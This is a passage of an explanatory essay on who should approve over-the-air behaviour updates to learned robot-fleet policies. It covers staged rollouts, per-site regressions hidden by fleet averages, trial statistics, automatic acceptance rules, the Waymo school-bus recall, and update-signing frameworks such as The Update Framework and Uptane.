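# Human approval of over-the-air behaviour updates to robot fleets, and what the update record should show

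## What is a behaviour update, and how does it reach a robot fleet?

A behaviour update is any remote change to weights, prompts, skills, settings or code that can alter what a robot physically does, such as how tightly it grips, how fast it turns or what path it takes across a floor where people walk. Manufacturers and operators send these updates over the air, meaning through a network connection instead of a cable or a technician's visit. Phones, cars and some medical devices already receive software this way. A single transmission can reach many robots at once, which raises the questions of who should approve a change before it runs on physical machines, and what a record would have to contain to show that a person judged that specific update safe for the specific place where it will run.

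### Policies, fleets and sites

A conventional factory robot repeats motions that an engineer programmed. A growing number of robots instead run a learned policy, a trained model that turns sensor readings and instructions into actions. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one on two-armed robots from the Chinese manufacturer AgiBot. It takes in three camera views and a short command such as "Make Tea", and outputs thirty joint positions at a time, which the robot executes in about a second. The policy's actions in a given scene depend on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts.

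A policy relies on other code to prepare camera images, turn joint positions into motor commands, store skills and recover from errors. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on self-improving robots, calls everything outside the learned models the harness, including prompts and memory. Changing the harness can alter how a robot moves, just as changing the weights can. A vendor therefore tests a compatible configuration, which is one combination of policy, other software, hardware revision, tools and calibration.

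A fleet is the set of robots that one organisation manages together. A site is one place where some of them work, with its own layout, tasks and people. For example, the American company Agility Robotics's Digit robots have operated for more than 65,000 hours across nine customer sites, according to Alliancy's *Robots humanoïdes*, a column on the humanoid business. A push is one release of one identified update to a stated set of robots. It may cover one of a vendor's sites or all of them.

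### The path of one update

Suppose a vendor's warehouse robots keep dropping wet cartons. The robots record camera images, arm movements and the outcome of each attempt, and upload the recordings. People label the recordings and often add demonstrations by steering an arm by hand. Training then adjusts the policy's weights so that its actions move closer to the ones that worked, or to ones that a second model predicts will succeed. This produces a candidate, which is a new file of numbers, usually the same size as the old one.

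The vendor then tests the candidate on stored data, in simulation or on its own robots. Zhou and colleagues sort such checks by whether the candidate runs with the existing interfaces, whether it fixes the failure it targets, and whether the robot can still do what it could do before. The last check matters because training on wet cartons may make the robot worse at handling dry ones. Zhou and colleagues also warn that simulation alone does not show that hardware is safe.

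Engineers then package the candidate with the software versions it needs and add a cryptographic signature, which lets a robot check where the file came from and whether anyone altered it. The signature does not show that the policy is safe. In *How are you handling firmware updates on fleet robots without bricking one?*, the forum user hadiaali describes a small fleet whose main computers update over the air, while the microcontrollers for motor control and safety still need a cable. An update can therefore replace some of a robot's software and leave the rest unchanged. One reply blames mixed versions for most of the unexplained faults that robot engineers face at night, and another wants each robot to change versions "as one unit or not at all". These are practitioners' opinions rather than measurements, and some of the posters build or sell update tools, but nobody in the thread argues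 for mixing versions.

In a staged rollout, the vendor releases the package to a few robots first, then to more if measured results stay acceptable. For example, five robots might get it on Monday and fifty on Thursday. This limits how many people a bad update can affect, but the first five robots are already working at someone's site, so someone still needs to decide whether the update may run there.

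A robot can download an update days before activating it. Some systems swap policies between tasks. For firmware, contributors to hadiaali's thread prefer to take the robot out of service, shut down its main software, then install and verify the update before returning the robot to work.

Once the new version is running, the vendor monitors success rates, stops, near misses and human interventions. Zhou and colleagues point out that the logs must distinguish the action the policy proposed from the action the robot executed. Otherwise, a safety filter that keeps correcting a bad policy will make the policy look good.

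Rollback returns the robot to an earlier configuration. A robot can do part of this on its own if it keeps the old version in one storage slot, starts the new one from another, and makes the new one the default only after a self-check passes. But such a self-check mostly tests whether the software starts, and a policy that starts correctly may still swing an arm too wide. Zhou and colleagues note that restoring an earlier policy cannot reverse a mechanical fault or changed friction. It also cannot undo an injury the arm has already caused.

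### Why new weights are not an ordinary patch

Suppose an engineer lowers a speed setting from 1.0 to 0.8 metres per second. A reviewer can read that change, search for every place where the code uses the setting, and form a fair idea of what will happen. Weights offer no such foothold. Write the policy as a function *f* with weights θ, which maps an observation *o* and an instruction *g* to an action, and leave aside the randomness that many policies use. If training shifts the weights by a small amount Δ, the action changes by roughly

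*f*(*o*, *g*; θ + Δ) − *f*(*o*, *g*; θ) ≈ *J*(*o*, *g*) Δ

where *J* gives the sensitivity of each part of the action to each weight. The shift Δ is the same everywhere, but *J* depends on what is in front of the camera and on what the instruction asks for. One set of new weights therefore produces a different change of movement in every scene, possibly none in most and a large one in a few. To find out which, somebody has to run the policy on those scenes. Reading Δ yields a very long list of numbers, none of which mentions cartons or elbows.

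The AgiBot experiment illustrates how changing part of a policy can affect many tasks. In its online stage, Wang and colleagues froze the part of the policy that processes images and language and trained only the smaller module that generates movements. Six of the eight task scores changed. The juice score rose by 0.16 and the tea score by 0.17, though nobody had edited anything labelled "juice" or "tea". The open-cooler score rose by only 0.03, which could be chance.

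A one-line mistake in image-processing code can disturb everything a robot does, just as a change to the model's weights can. A careful reader has some chance of tracing the effect of a code change before the robot moves, but the evidence about new weights has to come almost entirely from the robot's behaviour. Anyone can read a change to a prompt, but its effect depends on those same weights and is about as hard to predict as the effect of changing them.

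### Learning while Deploying

AgiBot's system runs the whole path as a continuous loop. Wang and colleagues first trained a policy on 652.5 hours of stored data, which included demonstrations, earlier successes and failures, and sessions in which operators deliberately explored ways to fail. They then put the policy on 16 robots. Four robots restocked mock grocery shelves, freezers and coolers, and three were assigned to each of the other tasks, which were brewing tea, making fruit juice, mixing cocktails and packing shoes.

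Each robot uploaded complete episodes, where an episode is one attempt at a task. A central learner trained the policy on a roughly equal mix of stored data and new uploads, and sent the updated policy to the fleet every 50 training steps. In a separate eight-hour profiling run, an episode took a median of 41 seconds to become available for training, and a new policy took a median of 38 seconds to reach a robot, which loaded it before its next episode. Each online experiment lasted four hours and yielded about 60 robot-hours of data.

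The average score across the eight tasks rose from 0.76 for a policy trained only on demonstrations to 0.95. The tea score rose from 0.64 to 0.89 and the cocktail score from 0.70 to 0.93, and the long tasks took about 24 seconds less on average. The long tasks were marked step by step, with half marks for a step that needed a retry, so the 0.95 is not quite a success rate. A comparison method, in which the policy learned from human corrections, raised the average to 0.85, but its tea score fell from 0.64 to 0.60.

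Throughout the process, people took control when a robot needed correcting, labelled episodes as successes or failures, and scored the evaluations. But Wang and colleagues describe no human approval between one version and the next. Their published pseudocode sends the latest policy to every robot whenever the number of training steps is divisible by the synchronisation period. That loop includes no test between training and deployment, and no subset of robots receives the policy first. They also list as a limitation that their learning framework does not explicitly model execution safety.

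This was a research run with operators ready to intervene, and a counter is a sensible way to run one, so it would be unfair to treat it as AgiBot's practice with paying customers. But *Learning while Deploying* (AGIBOT, 2026), the company's plain-language account, suggests that large-scale deployment in homes, stores and factories could become part of the training pipeline. A person who wanted to examine every version would have to slow the loop down a great deal.

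This loop builds on an earlier system, *SOP* (2026), by Pan, Feng and colleagues, in which robots apply new weights at "safe boundaries", for instance between episodes. The stated reason is that a change mid-episode would corrupt the logged data. Switching between tasks probably also helps the people nearby, but the paper does not give that as a reason.

Other fleets can be updated without a download to the robots. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study with up to 96 robots, each robot sends its observations to cloud servers and gets back the next chunk of actions. The policy is on the servers, so replacing it changes how the robots move without changing the files on them, and an inventory of each robot's installed software would miss the update. Different versions may also be controlling different robots at the same moment. The system attaches the policy version to every reply,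 so anyone who kept the replies could later work out which version moved which arm.

### What companies send to their robots

Commercial practice is harder to see than research, and the best view of it comes from *Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems* (Bogle and Corpuz, 2026), a March talk about Agility's fleets. The company's device platform has to deliver software, configurations, models, calibrations, and secrets and credentials over the air. A learned model is only one of these items, and a new calibration can shift a hand's position without changing the model. The platform manages chargers and safety systems as well as robots, though the slides don't specify how much of a safety system can be changed remotely.

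Agility's deployments are also declarative: engineers specify which versions the devices should have, and software brings each device into line. Robots on warehouse Wi-Fi lose their connection often, so a robot that was offline during a push may take the update hours later, after the engineers who were watching have gone home. Bogle and Corpuz mention neither a staged rollout nor an approval step, but conference slides leave out a lot, so the omission is weak evidence of what Agility does. Bogle and Corpuz list auditability of changes among the practices they want to adopt from cloud operations.

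A behaviour update to a consumer robot need not involve any learning. Gasgoo's *Noetix Robotics Rolls Out OTA V3.2.0 Update for Bumi Robot* (2026) covers a November release for a Chinese humanoid and mentions no new weights. After the update, Bumi dances in time with background music and starts a storage sequence by itself when its battery falls below 5%. Users can also control several units together and program motions in the cloud. Cloud programming creates another route for updates, since any motion users program later will also change what the robots do. Unitree, another Chinese manufacturer, wants to automate as much of the upgrade process as possible, with people still assessing performance, according to TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids* (2026).

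### Keeping, sending and authorizing

Shipping an update involves three separate decisions. A person or a program decides that a trained candidate is worth keeping. Someone gives an account push permission, which is the right to send updates to robots, and may do so months before the update exists. Someone also decides that this particular update may run in a particular building.

Zhou and colleagues distinguish accepting a change from releasing it. An accepted change becomes the starting point for later versions. Release is "the separate authorization for physical operation under specified conditions and safeguards", and it covers restricted trials too. A candidate can earn acceptance by performing better than its predecessor. For release, they ask for evidence about the intended conditions and about the complete combination of components, including the policy, image processing, monitor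 and backup controller. A higher score does not supply that evidence, even when it comes from an independent test that the training process could not influence, because a candidate can outperform an unsafe predecessor and still be unsafe.

This is a proposal from a survey, not a description of how the industry works, but it applies well to the AgiBot loop, where a counter replaces both decisions. Zhou and colleagues want records to separate human involvement in operational safety from human involvement in choosing which updates to keep. This prevents readers from mistaking operators' work for approval of an update. The AgiBot operators corrected arms and labelled episodes all day, but that work did not include judging whether the next version was fit to run.

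Release in this sense does not specify who decides or which site the decision covers. Site authorization is a narrower decision, made by a named person, that one identified update may run at one identified site under stated conditions. Push permission cannot replace it, because that permission belongs to an account and does not depend on which update the account sends. A release engineer may have valid permission to push to all nine of a vendor's sites, and a candidate update that passed every test, without knowing that one customer moved a walkway last week.

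## Why can an update that improves the fleet be unsafe at one site?

Take a hypothetical vendor with 500 warehouse robots at 40 sites. At one site, all 25 robots have an older gripper whose fingers close more slowly. Every robot in the fleet completes 95% of its picks. The vendor then trains a new policy, mostly on recordings from the newer gripper, and the policy learns to start lifting a moment sooner. Success rises to 97% on 475 robots. It falls to 80% on the other 25, because the arm now lifts before the older fingers are tight. The fleet average still goes up:

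0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 80% = 96.15%

If each robot attempts 600 picks a day, the failures look like this:

| Robots | Success before | Success after | Failures per day before | Failures per day after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 475 with the newer gripper | 95% | 97% | 14,250 | 8,550 |
| 25 with the older gripper | 95% | 80% | 750 | 3,000 |
| All 500 | 95% | 96.15% | 15,000 | 11,550 |

The vendor's dashboard shows 3,450 fewer failures a day across the fleet, while people at the one site deal with four times as many failures as before. Because that site has only a twentieth of the robots, its success rate could fall to 57% before the update stopped raising the fleet average.

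Success rates are also a poor measure of safety. A dropped carton is a nuisance if it lands on a conveyor, but it can injure someone if it falls from shoulder height beside a walkway. A robot that succeeds 80% of the time behind a fence may well be safer than one that succeeds 97% of the time among people. Protective limits on speed and force might keep the arm from hitting anyone, but would probably do little to prevent injuries from falling cartons.

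### The tested unit is a configuration

*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, works through a similar case in which a vendor has a new policy for laboratory robots that remove caps from vials. The release manifest lists the weights, the image preprocessing, the units and scaling of the actions, the controller code and its gains (how hard the controller pushes to correct an error), the motor firmware and the supported hardware revisions. It also ties each robot to a checked calibration of its own camera, tool and force sensor, because two parts with the same name can need different calibration values. The monograph treats the tests as validating this whole compatible configuration, so the same weights are untested in another configuration.

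An output of 0.5 from the policy might mean half a centimetre under one convention and half of a joint's range under another, so running new weights with an old convention can turn a useful correction into a lunge. Timing mismatches also cause errors: *Physical AI* gives the example of a tool moving at half a metre per second, which a 20-millisecond mismatch puts off by a centimetre. If the older warehouse gripper closes 80 milliseconds late at that speed, the hand rises four centimetres before the fingers have a proper hold.

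In the vial example, a few robots run supervised trials of the new release while others stay on the old one for comparison. The vendor sets the acceptance criteria beforehand, and they cover contact forces, temperature and human interventions as well as completed tasks. The trials include runs with warm motors, since a grip that holds in the morning may slip after hours of work. The vendor separates the results by configuration because a better fleet average "can conceal a regression on one gripper revision". The example is an illustration in a monograph, not a report from a working fleet, but the arithmetic of the warehouse example is a good reason to follow its procedure.

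A staged rollout that picks robots at random is a weak substitute. If the warehouse vendor chose its first five robots this way, there would be a 77% chance that none of them had the older gripper. With fifty robots, the chance drops to about 7%. The vendor can do much better by looking up which grippers it has in service and testing on each kind, but the inventory won't include unrecorded differences such as worn finger pads or a camera mount that someone knocked last month.

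### Which evidence survives a change

According to Zhou and colleagues, showing that a capability transfers does not show that the safety evidence transfers with it. A vendor therefore can't generally assume that a new policy inherits the safety case of the old one, or that tests at one site count for the next. Zhou and colleagues describe two methods that offer guarantees for moving a policy to a new setting. One assumes that the laboratory and deployment environments come from the same statistical distribution. The other needs compatible action spaces and a mapping between the old and new states that preserves the safety conditions. Replacing the image encoder (the part of the policy that turns pictures into numbers) can break that mapping even when the task stays the same.

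Zhou and colleagues list what a developer should check before reusing old evidence. After a change to the policy, the developer should measure safety in both the earlier and the current conditions, and count the trials that took place during training. After a change to hardware or an interface, the developer should check sensing errors, actuator limits, control timing and the state in which one controller hands over to another. They present the list as their own synthesis, so no experiment shows that it is complete. In the warehouse case, an engineer following the list would have checked control timing on the older gripper, where the fault was.

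Monitors also need checking after an update. Some failure detectors use the policy's internal features, and an update can change both those features and the situations the robot ends up in. An unchanged detector that worked well before the update may then miss failures or raise false alarms. Zhou and colleagues also cite simulated experiments by Coursey and colleagues in which reducing a policy's forgetting of old skills did not reliably preserve its safety.

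Recordings from a site can't replace testing an update on a robot there, although they are useful for comparing image-processing software and diagnosing failures. They contain what the cameras saw after the old policy's actions, and as *Physical AI* points out, different actions would have produced different observations. For example, a warehouse recording of an old gripper lifting at the old moment can't show what the carton does when the arm lifts early.

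### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a vendor does test on the right gripper at the right site, and nothing goes wrong. If the true chance of failure is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large

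Twenty clean trials are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%. After 120 clean trials, the upper bound is about 2.5%, which may be low enough for dropped cartons but is far too high for injuries. Bounding a harm rate at 1 in 100,000 attempts takes about 300,000 clean trials. The hypothetical fleet makes that many attempts in one day, so at that rate it would hurt about three people a day.

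The formula also holds only if the trials resemble the work. Three hundred thousand picks of dry cartons without a failure provide very little evidence about wet ones, as do trials on a fresh gripper about a worn one. Choosing among candidates weakens the bound further. If a vendor tries ten candidates, each with a true failure rate of about 2.5%, there is roughly a 40% chance that at least one gets through 120 trials without a failure. The vendor would naturally ship that one, and its clean record would overstate its reliability. Zhou and colleagues ask for fresh evidence or a statistical correction when developers reuse test results in this way.

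The risk from frequent updates also adds up. If each update has at most a 1% chance of causing a safety violation while it is in service, the strongest guarantee for twelve updates is that the chance of any violation is at most 12%. Zhou and colleagues add that each of the twelve bounds must be valid for the system at the time, so it can't come from an estimate made with a model that the vendor has since replaced.

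### Results from 96 robots

*Learning from Fleet Experience*, the study with up to 96 AgiBot robots, has some of the best public data on how an update carries over to machines that did not help to train it. The researchers began with policies trained on human demonstrations and corrections. The robots then practised on their own, and people marked each attempt as a success or a failure. Further training favoured successful movements from situations similar to those that had preceded failures. The five tabletop tasks were arranging flowers, folding a T-shirt, charging a phone, assembling a stool and packing a phone into its box.

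For each policy and task, the researchers ran 120 trials, 60 on each of two robots that had contributed no training data. The policies from the largest fleets succeeded in 93.3% to 99.2% of trials. On phone packing, practice by 96 robots raised success from 79.2% to 98.3%. These are strong results for multi-step work with two arms, but every policy failed at least once in its 120 trials. The best succeeded in 119, which puts the upper bound on its failure rate at about 3.9%.

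Some of the intermediate policies became much worse on the held-out robots after further training. Before any autonomous practice, the initial stool-assembly policy succeeded in 76 of 120 trials on those robots. After further training with human corrections on a single robot, it succeeded in 2. Phone charging fell from 19 successes to 1 after the same kind of training. The researchers suggest that the policies may have overfitted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. All the evaluations used the held-out robots, so the figures don't show how well these policies did on the robot used for training. But the vendor of such an update could easily have seen an improvement on its own test robot.

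Individual robots of the same model can differ too. One phone-charging policy, trained with corrections from eight robots, succeeded in 43 of 60 trials (72%) on the first held-out robot and 28 of 60 (47%) on the second. The pooled success rate of 59% hides that difference. Such differences shrank as policies were trained on more robots, and the two robots were never more than two successes apart with policies from the largest fleets. This is evidence that varied experience makes a policy less sensitive to the particular robot.

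The evidence comes from two robots, though. If an update works on two robots drawn at random from a large fleet, the same formula with *n* = 2 rules out only that more than 78% of the fleet would have trouble with it. Running another thousand trials on those two robots would not change this figure, because *n* is the number of robots. The trials also measured whether the robots got the flowers into the vase and the lid onto the box, not how often a robot would injure someone.

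### An automatic rule for accepting updates

A vendor that releases frequent updates will want software to reject the bad ones. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule for doing this. In its system, Robo-COP, a language model called the orchestrator chooses when to use the learned policy and when to use scripted movements. If failures keep recurring, the system trains a candidate policy on its own successful movements and tests it over the next 25 attempts at the task. When the candidate fails, the orchestrator can fall back on the current policy or a script.

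Two conditions have to hold over those attempts:

succ(*W*) ≥ *b* − 0.1

*r*_c(*s*) ≥ *r*_inc(*s*) − 0.1, for every skill *s* in *S*_obs

Here succ(*W*) is the share of attempts in the trial window that succeeded, and *b* is the recent success rate with the current policy. The second line compares how often the candidate and the current policy finish a given skill, such as picking up a cup. The set *S*_obs contains the skills that earlier accepted updates targeted and that have enough calls to compare. If fewer than five attempts used the candidate, the outcome is STARVED and the system discards the candidate. If either condition fails, the outcome is REVERT and the current policy stays. If both hold, a second language model checks whether the candidate achieved the goal of its training, and it can veto the update. If it does not, the outcome is ADOPT.

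The rule does catch bad updates. Across ten simulated tasks, it rejected 5 of 12 candidates. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version that retrained on a fixed schedule and deployed every result. On a task of returning a misplaced object, that version ended with 50% success on fresh tests, while the unchanged policy had 92%. Robo-COP rejected its first candidate for the same task, accepted a later one and reached 86%. Across all ten tasks, average success was 73.8% for Robo-COP, 65.8% for the fixed schedule and 64.8% for the unchanged policy. On physical robots, one accepted update raised success on a lidded-pot task from 35% to 70%, though each figure comes from only 20 tests.

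The gaps in the rule are in the second condition. A skill with fewer than five candidate calls cannot block adoption. If a robot needs a skill, such as clearing a jam, in one attempt out of 25, the chance of seeing it five times in the window is about 0.3%, so the check would almost never apply to it. The candidate could fail at that skill every time and still pass, especially as the orchestrator may rescue the attempt with a script. The list of protected skills also starts empty, so the first update gets no skill-by-skill regression check. A call can also count as finished when the arm merely stops moving. The reviewing model checks for real success, but on the skills that the update was meant to improve.

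The rule therefore rejects a candidate that has too few trials overall, but passes a skill that has too few trials of its own. This is a reasonable compromise for a research system that aims to raise task success, since requiring five calls of every rare skill would make each evaluation very long. For safety, too few trials of a skill should also lead to rejection, because the movements a robot seldom makes, such as recovering a slipping load next to a person, may be among the most dangerous.

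The margins also allow a slow decline. After each adoption, the new policy's own results help set the next value of *b*, so a success rate could in principle fall from 80% to 70% and then to 60% without breaking the first condition. Some bad candidates will also pass by chance. If *b* is 80%, a candidate needs at least 18 successes in 25 attempts, and one with a true success rate of 65% will get them about 31% of the time.

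In the hypothetical warehouse fleet, whether the update meets the first condition depends on which results are counted. The pooled success rate of 96.15% is well above the 85% threshold, so the update goes out everywhere. At the site with the older grippers, the true rate is 80%, which is below the threshold. With only 25 attempts there, the update would still pass about 23% of the time. With 250 attempts, which 25 robots complete in less than half an hour, the chance is under 3%. A vendor can therefore find a large drop in success at one site quickly if it counts that site separately. An increase in rare injuries is much harder to find, for the reason given by the 3/*n* rule.

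### Testing at scale before release

A company with enough robots can at least run them for a long time before customers get the update. Boston Dynamics describes doing this for a learned component in the walking software of Spot, its four-legged inspection robot. Engineers first tested the candidate in simulation on increasingly difficult scenarios, such as ever more slippery floors. They checked that it improved performance in the scenarios they cared about and maintained it in hundreds of others where the existing software already did well. They then ran the candidate on an internal fleet that walks around the clock, on stairs and various floors, indoors and outdoors, for more than 2,000 hours a week in total. When engineers could reproduce a robot's fall in simulation, they added it to the training or test scenarios.

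This is the company's own account, written partly to promote the release, but the amount of testing is well suited to measuring falls. Boston Dynamics puts the average time between falls at hundreds of hours for the earlier controller, so the robots should fall several times in 2,000 hours, and a few weeks of running would reveal a large change in the rate. Rarer events need much more testing. To show with 95% confidence that an update causes an event no more than once in 100,000 hours, the same fleet would have to walk for nearly three years without that event occurring.

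A test fleet also covers only the places its engineers have thought to imitate. Boston Dynamics mentions a customer whose Spot has to step over the edge of a liquid-containment basin, on a floor that may be wet or greasy. Engineers could not build a test for that basin until they knew about it.

### A school-bus fault in a fleet of cars

No public case from a robot fleet has comparable regulatory detail, so the nearest evidence comes from road vehicles. In December 2025 the self-driving company Waymo recalled 3,067 cars because their software could let them drive past stopped school buses, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). The regulator is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The recall consisted of another software update, which had already reached all the affected cars by 17 November.

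NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* ties the fault to software from the driverless release of 20 August 2025 up to, but not including, the release of 5 November. This implies that the August update introduced the fault, although American schools also reopen around then, and an older fault would have been hard to notice over the summer, when few school buses run. The report's chronology begins on 22 September, 33 days after the August release, when a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo found the event by monitoring its cars in service.

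It is less clear whether the violations clustered in one place. Texas officials counted at least 19, but *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* (Wessling, 2025) reports incidents in different states, including one that an Atlanta television station broadcast in September. The Texas total may reflect something about the roads there, or only that officials there were counting. To compare cities, we would need to know how many stopped buses the cars met in each. The recall therefore does not show a failure confined to one site, but it does show that one software version carried the same rare fault to thousands of vehicles, and that the fault appeared only in a particular situation.

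On 1 December, two weeks after the last car received the new software, another incident led the Texas school district to conclude that the changes had not fixed the fault, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. The district had asked Waymo to stop operating near its schools, and Waymo declined. NHTSA then asked the company whether it had fully implemented a fix.

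## What does permission to push an update prove?

Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses while running the company's own software release. That release would presumably have passed checks on who sent it and whether anyone had altered it along the way. Most controls on software updates are of this kind. They block unauthorized senders and catch tampering, and a robot fleet badly needs both protections, but they provide almost no information about how a robot arm will move beside a particular walkway.

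### Accounts and roles

Companies commonly use role-based access control to decide who may push an update. An administrator defines roles such as "release engineer", gives each one permissions, and assigns accounts to them. When someone tries to push an update, the server checks whether one of the account's roles permits that action on those robots. The permission combines an account, an action and a scope, which might be one robot, one site or the entire fleet, but it usually doesn't specify the update. The server therefore treats a harmless bug fix the same as the policy that lifts a carton before the older gripper has closed.

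Permanent permissions are risky because a thief can use a forgotten account at any hour. With just-in-time access, an engineer requests a role for a task and the role expires afterwards. An engineer who needs the role for two hours a week holds it about 1% of the time. Break-glass access is an emergency route around the normal controls, for use when a fleet is misbehaving and the person who usually grants access is unavailable. Companies tend to attach alarms and a later review to it. Break-glass access needs particular care on robots because the emergency fix is also a behaviour update, and someone probably wrote it in a hurry.

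A service account lets a program, such as a build pipeline, log in and push an update without anyone at a keyboard. The person who set up the account may have left the company years ago.

Bogle and Corpuz list several of these controls among the core requirements for Agility's platform: break-glass access, just-in-time, role-based access for connections into the company's devices, and short-lived or revocable identities. The slides don't specify whether a role covers one group of robots or all of them, or whether an administrator can limit it to a single release.

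Argo CD keeps deployed software matched to a description that engineers store in a version-control repository. With a tool like this, anyone who can change the description can in effect push an update, even without an account on a single robot. If a company secures its fleet console but neglects the repository, someone could still push an unauthorised update that way.

### What a signature covers

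Role checks usually happen on the vendor's servers. A signature lets each robot check the package for itself. The signer computes a hash *H*(*m*), a short fingerprint of the package *m* that changes if anyone alters the file, and combines it with a private key *sk*. The robot holds the matching public key *pk*:

σ = Sign(*sk*, *H*(*m*))

Verify(*pk*, *H*(*m*), σ) = true or false

If the signature check returns true, someone with control of the private key signed exactly this file. *Security Considerations for Code Signing* (Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues, 2018), a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes how a company should sign firmware. The company signs test versions with a separate development key, which robots in the field would not accept. When the code is ready to ship, one or more approvers examine it under the company's policy. The signing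 system confirms that they approved it and signs it with the production key, which is probably stored in a dedicated hardware module.

Cooper and colleagues treat a signature as reflecting the organisation's acceptance of the software, and they want organisations to vet code before signing it. A signature can therefore reflect a good deal of human judgement, but the robot can't check whether it does. Verification returns "true" whether the signature followed six months of testing or a quick glance. Their paper also lists an honest mistake, alongside insider attacks and break-ins, as a way for harmful code to get signed.

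The signature on an old file can also remain valid after the vendor finds a fault in the file. Cooper and colleagues recommend signing the version number along with the code, so that a device can reject any version older than the one it runs. They also suggest that companies consider requiring two people to approve code for signing, and that whoever administers the signing system should not be the person who submits code to it.

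### The Update Framework

The Update Framework is a public specification for protecting software updates of any kind. Its core ideas come from work by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. It divides the signing among four roles:

- **Root** lists the trusted keys for every role and how many of them must sign.
- **Targets** lists the files that a device may trust, with their hashes and sizes. It can delegate part of this authority, for instance to a supplier.
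- **Snapshot** lists the current version of every targets file, which prevents an attacker from combining pieces of different releases.
- **Timestamp** is a short statement, which an automated process signs again at intervals, containing the hash of the latest snapshot.

A robot using the framework would download the timestamp first. If the timestamp pointed to a new snapshot, the robot would fetch that, then the targets list, then the update, checking each against the previous file. It would stop if a signature was missing, a file did not match or a date had expired. An attacker who controls the network can still block all updates, but the robot would detect that it had stopped receiving current information.

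The number of keys that must sign for a role is its signature threshold. Suppose a role has three keys and a threshold of two. A thief with one key can't sign anything that robots will accept, and an owner who loses one can still issue updates. If each key has an independent 1% chance of theft in a year, the chance that thieves get at least two is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

This calculation does not hold if two of the keys are on the same laptop. The specification also permits a single key for everything, though it calls this insecure, so a vendor's statement that it uses the framework means little unless the vendor also states the thresholds.

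The Update Framework forbids online keys, which software can use automatically, for any role that devices ultimately trust for the files they install. A server may refresh the timestamp on its own but may not authorize the files that robots should trust. It's hard to see how AgiBot's automatic training loop could follow this rule, since someone would have to fetch an offline key for every version.

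Even when every key is where it should be, the files are "opaque to the framework". The framework handles a text file, a program and a set of weights in the same way, and it doesn't check whether the weights make a robot's arm swing too wide.

### How Uptane sends an image to one vehicle

With The Update Framework, the device's own software chooses among the trusted files. Carmakers need to make that choice centrally, because cars differ and each one contains many small computers with their own software. Uptane, a standard for updating road vehicles, therefore uses two repositories. The Image repository holds the software images and signed metadata about them. It is controlled mainly by people and changes fairly rarely. The Director repository, which is mostly automatic, selects which image goes to which computer. *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017), a slide presentation,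 assigns offline keys to the Image repository and online keys to the Director.

An update then takes these steps:

1. The car's main computer sends the Director a signed manifest. It contains the vehicle's identifier and, for each small computer, a serial number and the hash of the installed software.
2. The Director compares the manifest with its inventory and chooses a set of images, taking account of dependencies and conflicts between them.
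3. It signs metadata that pairs each image with the serial number of the computer that should install it.
4. The main computer checks that the Director's metadata match the Image repository's. The file name, length and hash must agree, and so must the hardware type and release counter where the carmaker includes them in this comparison.
5. The receiving computer finds the entry with its own serial number, checks the hardware type and the hash, installs the image and reports what it now runs.

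Someone who steals only the Director's key can't make the main computer accept their own software, because the Image repository would have no matching entry. Computers with little processing power may check only the Director's metadata, which gives them less protection.

Uptane covers ground vehicles, but the standard mentions medical devices and autonomous aircraft as possible uses, and a robot fleet has much the same structure. Whether it would have stopped the bad update at the warehouse with older grippers depends on what the vendor had recorded. The hardware type describes the computer that receives the file, and robots with old and new grippers may well have identical computers. A vendor could add the gripper revision to the Director's inventory and block the new policy for the older one, but someone would first have to know that the two are incompatible. The identifiers also don't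 show where a robot works, because its serial number stays the same when a customer moves it from a fenced cell to an open aisle.

The standard expressly leaves out how the Director should choose among images, and also leaves out malware inside a trusted package. These limits are sensible for a standard about delivery, but they exclude the questions that matter most for site authorization.

Protection against old versions slows recovery when the old version is the safe one. To return its fleet to last month's policy, a vendor that uses release counters has to issue the old weights as a new release with a higher counter. Unless the vendor signed such a fallback in advance, someone has to get to the offline keys while the robots are misbehaving.

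| Mechanism | What a passed check establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Role-based access control | The account may take this action on these robots | Whether its owner was using it, and what the update does |
| Just-in-time access | The permission was active at the time | Whether the push matched the stated task |
| Break-glass access | Someone used the emergency route | Whether there was an emergency, and whether the fix is safe |
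| Service account | A program with this credential sent the push | Which person, if any, chose this update |
| Code signature | A holder of the private key signed this exact file | Whether the file is current, meant for this robot or safe |
| Two-person release | Two accounts confirmed the push | What the two people looked at |
| The Update Framework | Enough keys signed, and the file is unaltered and belongs to the current release | Whether it suits this machine, and what it does |
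| Uptane, with full checks | The same, and the Director assigned the file to this computer | Whether the choice was right, and where the machine is working |

### Four pushes of the same policy

Suppose an authorized engineer sees the fleet average rise under the policy that lifts too early for the older gripper, and pushes that policy to every site in good faith. Every check passes, as it should, because the checks are meant to stop attackers and she isn't one. The log shows her name beside the push. After an injury, someone could easily read that entry as proof that she approved the policy for the site, but it establishes only that her account sent it.

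A pipeline might instead push the policy under a service account because the candidate passed its tests. Someone chose those tests, and someone gave the account its permission, but both decided before these weights existed, so they approved a rule for releasing updates rather than this update. If the pipeline can also use the signing key, the signature adds no further judgement and shows only that the pipeline reached its last step.

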